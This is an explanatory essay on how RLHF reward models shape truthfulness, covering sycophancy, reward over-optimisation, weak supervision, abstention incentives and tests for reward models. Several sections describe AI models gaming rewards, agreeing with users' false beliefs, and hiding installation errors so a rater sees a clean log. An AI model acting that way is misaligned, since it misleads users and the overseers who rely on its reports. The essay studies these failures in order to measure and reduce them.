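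OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which corresponds to a λ of 50. At that pressure, the formula would raise the false answer on the hard question from 30% to 99.9%. The pressures in the table are mild by comparison, and a 54 to 46 split among raters could in principle lead a model to give the false answer almost every time. The 99.9% figure isn't a forecast for InstructGPT, because a real training run can stop well short of the theoretical optimum, and the formula leaves out the ordinary text that OpenAI's main models also trained on at the same time.

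### When training makes a behaviour more common

A real model can phrase a true or false answer in countless ways, and each version has its own score. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers this case. Pick any behaviour, such as stating a falsehood or agreeing with a mistaken user. Let f(y) be 1 if answer y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the share of answers showing the behaviour changes by

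Cov(f(y), e^(λ r(y))) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(λr) than the others. Since Z is always positive, training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change can also be written as

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

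where s is the share of answers that showed the behaviour before training, m₁ is the average of e^(λr) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.21 when the model gives the false answer 30% of the time and 0.01 when it gives it 1% of the time. At mild pressure, a bad reward therefore does most damage on questions where the model was undecided, and a model that reliably knows the answer barely moves.

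At low pressure, the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. At high pressure, a few answers with exceptional scores can outweigh all the others, because the exponential grows so fast. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses as the pressure rises, and the same construction works for falsehoods. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while the most persuasive 5% of false answers score 3 and the rest score 0. False answers then average only 0.15. Starting from 30%, their share falls to 24% at λ = 1, then rises to 90% at λ = 3. A developer who compared only average rewards would miss this reversal and conclude that the reward model was safe to use.

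Counting how often raters prefer the truth can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose raters choose the false answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They choose false answers 54% of the time overall, yet the average reward gap favours the truth by about 0.09, because the glaring error earns such a low score. The average is misleading too, since the false answer still earns more than the true one in the other nine pairs.

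#### How often real rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues applied this theory to sycophancy. They used trivia and other factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to include pressure from the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

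For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three openly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had a higher average reward than those written to correct the user. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

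On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored correction above agreement, so they did penalise many of the errors. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measurement. The instructions for agreeing answers told the model never to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers more assertive and encouraging. Some of the gap may therefore come from the reward models scoring that style higher. Some prompts also do not cleanly test truth. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

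They then tested whether the gap predicted a change in behaviour, using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising N increases the pressure towards answers the reward model scores highly, without further training. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the rewards had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

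The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so some link between the two was almost inevitable. But the result does show that the gap carries over from answers that one set of models was instructed to write to answers that a different model wrote without such instructions. In a separate comparison of just one pair of models, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version its training started from.

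Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the preference for agreement comes from raters who share the user's misconception and so mark down a correction as wrong. This would be most likely when users rate their own conversations. If the conjecture is right, training on those ratings should produce more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent contractors.

#### Removing the incentive to agree

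Their proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, c, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

c = max(0, (1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ refers to agreeing answers and m₀ to correcting ones. If the reward already favours correction, c is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, c is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that this produces the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one.

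For the hard question above, if the user also believes the false answer, c is 0.16. This cancels the gap and leaves the false answer at its starting 30%. The correction stops training from making the false answer more likely, but it doesn't remove errors the starting model already made.

The correction also requires a detector that can recognise agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. A developer can provide both for trivia questions with known answers, but on a question like the clarithromycin one, the difficulty is knowing which belief is false. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They haven't trained a model with their correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

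### True answers that the model never gives

The optimisation formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a positive number, so a probability of zero stays zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes that even a well-trained reward model cannot bring out a correct answer that the starting model never produces.

PPO learns only from answers that the model writes during training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model gives every possible text some probability, but a true answer may still be too rare to appear. Suppose a model gives the true answer once in a million attempts and raters favour it by the full 2.75 points. The formula predicts that a pressure of 5 would raise it to nearly half of all answers. But with only about 31,000 prompts, as in InstructGPT's third stage, the true answer would probably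 never appear, so PPO could not reinforce it.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured this effect in a simple text game. A key usually opens a locked chest, but after it has failed twice, a hammer is more likely to work. They trained small language models from scratch on games in which they controlled how often players switched to the hammer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for getting out of the room.

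When players in the training games had switched at the right moment in 1 of 23 decisions, most runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When players had done so in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which reduced the remaining probability of the rare correct move by between a quarter and a half.

Each run grouped its attempts by problem, and the number of groups in which the hammer would win at least once predicted whether the run learned to switch. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that every earlier run had missed. The rewards came from the game itself, so they were always correct, unlike ratings from people.

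Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some studies that found real gains and others that found training mostly makes existing good answers more frequent. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that solved three competition mathematics problems neither its base model nor a conventionally trained version could solve. In the experiments of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), rewarding final outcomes helped only models that could already reach some complete solutions. Teaching a model to combine its existing skills could help it reach such solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

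For factual questions, this suggests a difference between facts a model can work out from what it has learned and facts it can't, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that has learned that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, can infer that the two drugs interact, and training may reward it for doing so.

### Over-optimisation

On the hard question in the example, the reward is wrong from the start, so optimising harder for it always makes the model less truthful. A reward that improves the model at first can also fail later through over-optimisation, when further training raises the score but lowers the quality the score is meant to measure.

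Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse at auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer out of a thousand is likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. They prove that, for best-of-N and similar methods, as optimization pressure increases, true quality must either rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With the false answer on the hard question, truthfulness falls throughout, so stopping training early would limit the damage but never produce a benefit.

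Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against these smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

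The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(a − cd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

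Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and it did not measurably improve the gold score for a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues cautioned that other training settings might give a different result.

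Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

The best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of ln n. A divergence of K allows a model to do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and they can't identify good answers outside that set. Once K exceeds ln M, optimising further brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

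The tests of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, but growth in line with ln M itself fitted almost as well in several tests, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact curve. The formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%.

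The law also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed about a third of the labels. With this noise, raters still chose the better answer more often than not, so the mistakes tended to cancel out over many comparisons. That doesn't happen on the hard question, where 54% of raters prefer the false answer and more comparisons only measure that wrong preference more precisely.

Neither experiment can show where the raters themselves are mistaken. Both use the gold model to represent what raters want, so they can show only where a small reward model departs from the gold model. A persuasive falsehood that the gold model scored highly would count as a success.

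*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score do better than others on standard tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model trains against them.

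### What the example assumes

The worked example leaves out a good deal, and some of its simplifications flatter the method:

- Raters who notice an error always reject the answer. If they reject it only 80% of the time, perhaps because their instructions put helpfulness first, the gap on the easy question falls from 2.75 to 1.15.
- Raters never mistake a true answer for a false one. They may well do so when the truth contradicts a common belief, and the gap then shrinks further.
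- Each question has one true answer and one false one. Real answers often mix the two, and a long, useful answer can carry a small error that costs it nothing.
- Training reaches the optimum of the formula. Real training only approximates it, which weakens the effect on easy and hard questions alike.

The most important assumption is that the reward model fits each question exactly, which would need many raters' choices on every question. If only one rater has compared the two answers, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so an exact fit would require an infinite gap in favour of whichever answer that rater happened to choose. OpenAI trained its reward model for only one pass over the comparisons, because further passes quickly made it worse at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

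A reward model therefore has to generalize across questions, and the gap between its scores for true and false answers to a hard question depends partly on what it has learned from easy ones. A general preference for accuracy would raise the true answer's score. But if the reward model has learned that raters like confident answers, it may reward a confident falsehood even where most raters would have caught it.

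## Testing the reward model on errors that are hard to check

A reward model may have learned to give high scores to true answers, or to answers that raters would believe. Both produce the same scores on easy questions, so distinguishing between them requires a test on hard questions.

### Why a reward model might learn to recognise truth

In thousands of easy comparisons on unrelated topics, the losing answer often contains an error and the winning answer doesn't. If pretraining gave the reward model some internal representation of whether a statement is true, training can fit all these comparisons by basing the score on that representation. This would take much less adjustment than learning separate rules for calendars, capital cities and cooking times. The false answer about clarithromycin would then score badly even if every rater had missed the error.

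For this to work, raters would only have to draw out a distinction the reward model could already make, without teaching it any pharmacology. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for hoping that a strong model could learn the right lesson from a less capable supervisor.

Checking an answer also tends to take less skill than producing one, which should help a reward model judge answers to questions beyond its training. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained reward models to judge solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them to judge solutions at levels 4 and 5, for which the training had included no correct answers.

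The reward models were good at picking out correct solutions. A language model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test covering all five levels. When a reward model re-ranked the solutions, the chosen answers were right on 52.5% of the problems. A majority vote among 256 solutions, with no reward model, reached 46% at best. Re-ranking helped most on the harder problems.

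Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, or seven more correct answers out of about 262. When PPO started from a model trained on better worked solutions, it added three correct answers. With a different method that included training on the hard problems, the number of correct answers fell by eleven.

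Mathematics is probably a favourable case because hard problems contain many of the same algebraic steps as easy ones, so skill at checking steps carries over. Knowing the length of a leap year, by contrast, doesn't help anyone check a drug interaction. Sun and colleagues also assumed that the labels on easy problems were good and trained the reward models only on those, whereas raters in RLHF also label hard questions and get some of them wrong.

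A developer could discard comparisons on questions that raters can't settle, which would at least stop the reward model from learning the raters' mistakes on those questions.

### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied what happens when the labels contain errors. They trained a small model on correct labels and then used it to label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. To see how well the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

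They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large model the student closed. If the small model scores 60%, the well-taught model 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap. A student that only copied the small model, its supervisor, would close none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

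Students recovered much less of the gap on the task most relevant to RLHF, predicting the human preferences in ChatGPT's training data. They usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Further training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

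Burns and colleagues also tried training on easy examples with no label errors. They trained models on chess puzzles with difficulty ratings below various cut-offs, the highest being 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before this training, and sometimes did slightly worse. However, they improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of about 1500. A penalty learned from easy factual errors might likewise extend to moderately difficult ones but not to the hardest.

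#### Errors that are easy to imitate

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In an experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues made it possible for the student to predict its supervisor's labels exactly. The student copied the errors and improved very little on its supervisor. When they instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors average out and have no pattern to learn.

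They then made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to 5%.

A user's stated belief may give a reward model a similar clue to which answer will win, especially if users rate their own conversations.

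A language model can probably imitate human errors more easily than a smaller model's errors, because its pretraining text contains so many human errors, along with the arguments people give for them. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold when the supervisors are people.

A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the limits of this kind of learning mainly to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that training should stop before the student fits the weak labels too closely. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree, so no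 improvement is guaranteed if they agree on everything.

### When predicting approval fits better than tracking truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented the opposing argument before these experiments, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people watching would still see a diamond, even though the system's own predictions would have to reflect the theft.

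The developers would like to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can't supply reliable answers for elaborate thefts, so they train it on simple situations that people fully understand and hope that it will also answer honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues thought this hope plausible. They then described two reporters that would pass the same training:

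- The "direct translator" takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into words. It reports the theft.
- The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage. It reports that the diamond is safe.

When people fully understand a situation, their conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. But if people make even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it predicts the mistake.

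The problem is worse for a reward model than for the reporter, because the reward model's loss function measures exactly how well it simulates raters. It would track truth only if truth were an easier pattern to learn, or if training stopped before it had learned the raters' errors.

The size of this effect depends on how lopsided the raters' mistakes are. In the earlier example, 94% of raters prefer the true answer on the easy question and 46% on the hard one. A reward model that predicts 94% on both has an average loss of 0.23 on the easy question, which is the lowest possible, but 1.55 on the hard one. Predicting 46% on the hard question would reduce the loss there to 0.69, so training pushes the reward model's prediction toward 46%.

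But the reward model may not fully learn the raters' slight preference for the false answer. If it gave both answers to the hard question the same score, its loss would be 0.693, against 0.690 for a perfect predictor of the raters. Few datasets could reveal such a small difference, so even a slight tendency to favour true answers could survive training. If 80% of raters chose the false answer, the lowest possible loss would be 0.50, and scoring the answers equally would add 0.19. The human simulator argument is therefore stronger for persuasive errors and popular misconceptions than for obscure facts on which raters divide almost evenly.

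### A rater who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats a similar concern mathematically. It considers raters who judge an AI system's work from incomplete evidence, such as a person who reads a chatbot's answer but not the web pages it is based on.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while a rater judges it from the log. The assistant can hide error messages by sending them to a place where the computer discards them. To see how this goes wrong, give each outcome an invented value:

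| What happened | What the rater sees | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | A clean log | 5 |
| The installation failed | An error message | 0 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid the error | A clean log | −1 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user won't know to fix it. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure 0 and a hidden failure −1. If the rater thinks a clean log has a 70% chance of meaning success, its expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2. Given two failed installations, one with a visible error and one with a clean log, the rater therefore prefers the one with the clean log. The reward model learns this preference, and training makes the assistant more likely to hide errors.

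The rater in this example reasoned sensibly and allowed for a possible hidden error. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what raters see depends only on what happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours whichever behaviour looks best to raters on average. The amount by which a rater overvalues an outcome, which Lang and colleagues call the overestimation error, is 4.2 for the hidden failure.

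They also prove that if the resulting behaviour isn't truly the best available, it must have at least one of two faults. It may look better than it is by increasing the overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation. It may also sacrifice real value to look good, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the model to intend to mislead.

A rater can read all of the false answer about clarithromycin without knowing the pharmacology needed to judge it. The mathematics covers raters who lack observations rather than expertise, but the incentive is much the same.

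Lang and colleagues show that if a developer knew exactly what raters believed on seeing each log, it could sometimes infer the true values from their choices. They also show that in other cases several sets of values fit the same choices, and more data can't determine which set is true.

Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so the reward model would never have to generalise to new ones. Burns and colleagues similarly note that a student model trained on unlimited flawed labels should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. A reward model trained only to fit raters' choices can therefore favour true answers more often than its raters do only if it fits those choices imperfectly. Real reward models do fit them imperfectly, so we have to measure whether they favour true answers more often than their raters.

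### How well reward models recognise factual errors

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a set of tests for reward models that includes one on factual accuracy. They had nine language models answer questions that real users had asked chatbots. Sometimes the models answered normally, and sometimes they had hidden instructions to insert subtle errors.

GPT-4o then labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels to form groups of one accurate and three inaccurate answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each group. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of groups where its pick was not the answer GPT-4o had labelled accurate, which left 475 questions. A reward model passes a question if it gives the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

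The best model on the factual test scored 87.2%, and the lowest scorer among the 21 leading models in the published table scored 67.4%. Both were language models set up to judge answers. The best conventional reward model scored 84.6%. If its three comparisons within each item were independent, which they probably aren't, that score would mean it chose the true answer in about 95% of pairs.

These 2025 scores show that reward models can recognise many factual errors, but they probably overstate how well reward models handle the hardest ones. Malik and colleagues found that items built only from errors models had made naturally were harder than items with errors models had inserted deliberately. There were too few natural errors to fill the test, so inserted errors made up slightly more than half of it. An inserted error may stand out because it conflicts with the rest of the answer, while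 a natural one tends to come with a supporting explanation.

The labelling method also removes difficult cases. Every error in the test is one that GPT-4o labelled inaccurate, and Claude had to agree on which answer was the most accurate. If both models judged a false statement to be accurate, it might even appear in the test as the correct answer. The researchers spot-checked the labels, but the test doesn't include data on how often human raters would catch each error, so it can't show whether a reward model is less accurate on errors that are harder for people to detect.

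#### What the starting model and the comparisons contribute

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from different starting models and sets of comparisons. The table gives the factual accuracy of the reward model that performed best overall for each combination. Tülu and Skywork are two public collections of comparisons.

| Starting model | Tülu comparisons | Skywork comparisons | Both |
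|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 79.6% | Not reported | 80.8% |

The larger Tülu model scored 5 to 8 points higher than the smaller one. This supports the hopeful argument, since a larger model has usually learned more facts and a reward model built on it seems to use some of them.

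The choice of comparisons made a larger difference. With the same starting model, reward models trained on the Tülu comparisons scored 8 to 13 points higher than those trained on Skywork. Since both had the same pretrained knowledge, the comparisons evidently affect how much of that knowledge a reward model uses when it rates answers.

Part of this difference may be an artefact, because GPT-4o both judged the Tülu comparisons and labelled the factual test. A reward model that had learned GPT-4o's opinions would have an advantage on that test even where those opinions were wrong.

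A high test score also doesn't guarantee good results in training. When reward models picked the best of 16 answers, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. In PPO training, the match between the reward model and the language model mattered more. One reward model scored 67.9% overall on the benchmark and raised a language model's average on other tests from 54.1 to 60.4. Another, built on a different starting model, scored 72.9% but raised the average only to 54.5.

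### Style that reward models prefer and people don't

Reward models can learn to reward the wrong features even when raters choose the correct answers. If accurate answers in the training data also tend to be longer or more technical, a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices from length and vocabulary without assessing accuracy.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly reward models respond to five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair, and four reward models trained on the Skywork comparisons scored the same answers.

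People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while the reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). Across all the features, reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Small imbalances in the training data may produce large preferences. In a sample of the Skywork comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. Some of the answers with jargon probably also showed real expertise. The reward models still developed a strong preference for jargon where it added nothing.

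The bias towards vagueness matters most for truthfulness. "Clarithromycin can affect how the body handles some medicines" is true, but a patient couldn't tell from it whether to stop taking simvastatin. A vague claim is harder to prove wrong, so raters have fewer chances to penalise it. A reward model that favours vagueness can therefore make a language model look more accurate while its answers become less useful.

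Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these preferences by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had the exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed, so a developer relying on that benchmark alone would have seen almost no sign of the preferences or of their reduction.

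### A test with matched pairs

A developer can measure directly whether a reward model's accuracy depends on what raters can detect. The test needs pairs of answers that differ in truth and as little as possible in anything else:

1. Collect false statements that the language model makes in normal use, and have specialists with access to sources confirm that they are false. Planted errors are cheaper, but they are likely to make the reward model look better than it is.
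2. For each one, find or write a true answer to the same question, preferably from the same model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so mixing authors could distort the result.
3. Have a language model rewrite both answers to the same length, format and tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote both members of their pairs, so that traces of the rewriting would not give one away. A specialist then has to check that the facts survived.
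4. Show the false answers to ordinary raters under the same conditions as in training, and sort the pairs by how many raters notice the error.
5. Score both answers with the reward model and report, for each group of pairs, how often the true answer scores higher.

A matched pair about clarithromycin might look like this:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| True | Clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, because it blocks the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. |
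| False | Clarithromycin doesn't raise simvastatin levels, because it acts on bacteria and not on liver enzymes. |

The test should include a similar number of questions where the true answer is reassuring, such as pairs of drugs that don't interact. Otherwise a reward model could score well by favouring warnings, even if it couldn't distinguish which drugs interact. The test also has to give the reward model any source text the answers depend on, which was missing in one disputed experiment on misleading answers.

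With 400 pairs in a group, the measured accuracy should be within about 5 percentage points of the true figure. Most of the effort goes into sorting the pairs by how often raters catch the error. If 20 raters each spend three minutes on every false answer, three groups of 400 require 1,200 hours of rating. Twenty raters give only a rough detection rate for any one answer, but that is enough to separate errors most people catch from errors most people miss.

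Low accuracy on hard pairs could simply mean that the reward model never learned the relevant facts. To check this, the developer should also ask the language model it was built from which answer in each pair is true. The invented results below show two reward models built from the same language model:

| Share of raters who notice the error | Language model, asked directly | Reward model A | Reward model B |
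|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 30% to 80% | 95% | 93% | 78% |
| Less than 30% | 91% | 88% | 45% |

Reward model A's preference for truth extends to errors that raters miss, but reward model B's does not, even though its underlying language model can identify most of those errors. If 80% of a test set came from the easiest group and 10% from each of the other two, A would average 95% and B 89%, and a developer who saw only the averages might consider either acceptable.

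It is a warning sign if the reward model's accuracy falls along with the detection rate while the language model's own accuracy stays high. Accuracy near 50% in the hardest group means that the reward model doesn't consistently favor true answers there. Accuracy reliably below 50% means that it favors the false answer more often, so further training with it is likely to make those falsehoods more common. If the language model also does badly when asked directly, the reward model probably lacks the knowledge it needs, and the developer will have to supply outside evidence.

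The developer can use the same pairs to test whether tone outweighs truth in the reward model's scores, by rewriting each true answer to sound cautious and each false answer to sound confident, then scoring them again. If the model scores the true answer higher in 90% of pairs when the tones match but in only 60% after the rewrite, the change in tone is causing it to score the false answer higher in about a third of the pairs it would otherwise get right.

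## Deciding how to reward "I don't know"

Even a rater who catches every error can't make a language model state a fact it never learned. If the model never learned whether clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, the rater can only choose between a guess and an abstention, such as "I don't know." The model learns to guess or abstain depending on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong guesses.

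### Why imitation can teach a model to invent

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitating written answers, the first stage of RLHF, can teach a model to make things up. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to give answers it already has. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model has never come across the film, the example teaches it to produce a title anyway.

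The people who write the answers can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a penalty for wrong ones can teach it the limits of its knowledge. Schulman thought models could already estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question. They could learn how to express uncertainty through imitation, and when to express it through reinforcement learning.

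Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and added that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for abstaining if it never abstains. The model therefore first has to learn to say "I don't know" by imitating some examples.

A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. Another replied that this was true only of the largest version. Either way, OpenAI measured it on closed-domain tasks, where the prompt supplies the facts, so the result is weak evidence about questions whose answers the model never learned. Other readers pointed out that training might teach the model the new fact. The evidence on this is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased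 it later.

### How training sets the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea directly. They sampled 12 answers to each of a set of trivia questions from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three copies of the model to imitate different answers:

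| Answers in the training examples | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly invented answers |
| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, the true answer to the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture, with abstention no more common than on familiar questions |

Training can teach a model what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get, even though it can't easily teach the answer to each one. The model then gives that kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice experiment where the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C, the model split its guesses on new unfamiliar questions between B and C.

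Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed if they also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained if there was no penalty for it.

Reward models also have defaults for unfamiliar answers. When the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were all correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers written by the pretrained model it was built from, which an automated fact checker had labeled. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

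They then used this cautious reward model to train a language model to write biographies. In a long answer like this, a model can abstain by leaving out a detail. After imitation alone, 47% of the claims in its biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with an ordinary reward model and 64% with the cautious one. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Both reward models led to about the same number of true claims, but the cautious one led to far fewer false ones.

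### When a guess pays

After pretraining, a base model makes up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem survives later training because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than one that knows the same facts but abstains. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might score it below an answer containing invented facts. Developers who aim for high scores on these tests will therefore favour guessing. Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing useful.

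A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose that the model is 70% confident that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, and that this confidence is well calibrated:

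| Penalty c | Confidence needed to guess | Average reward for guessing at 70% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | +0.7 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | Abstain |

A developer can also start from the confidence t that an answer should require and set c to t/(1 − t). Requiring 90% confidence means a penalty of 9. (The paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

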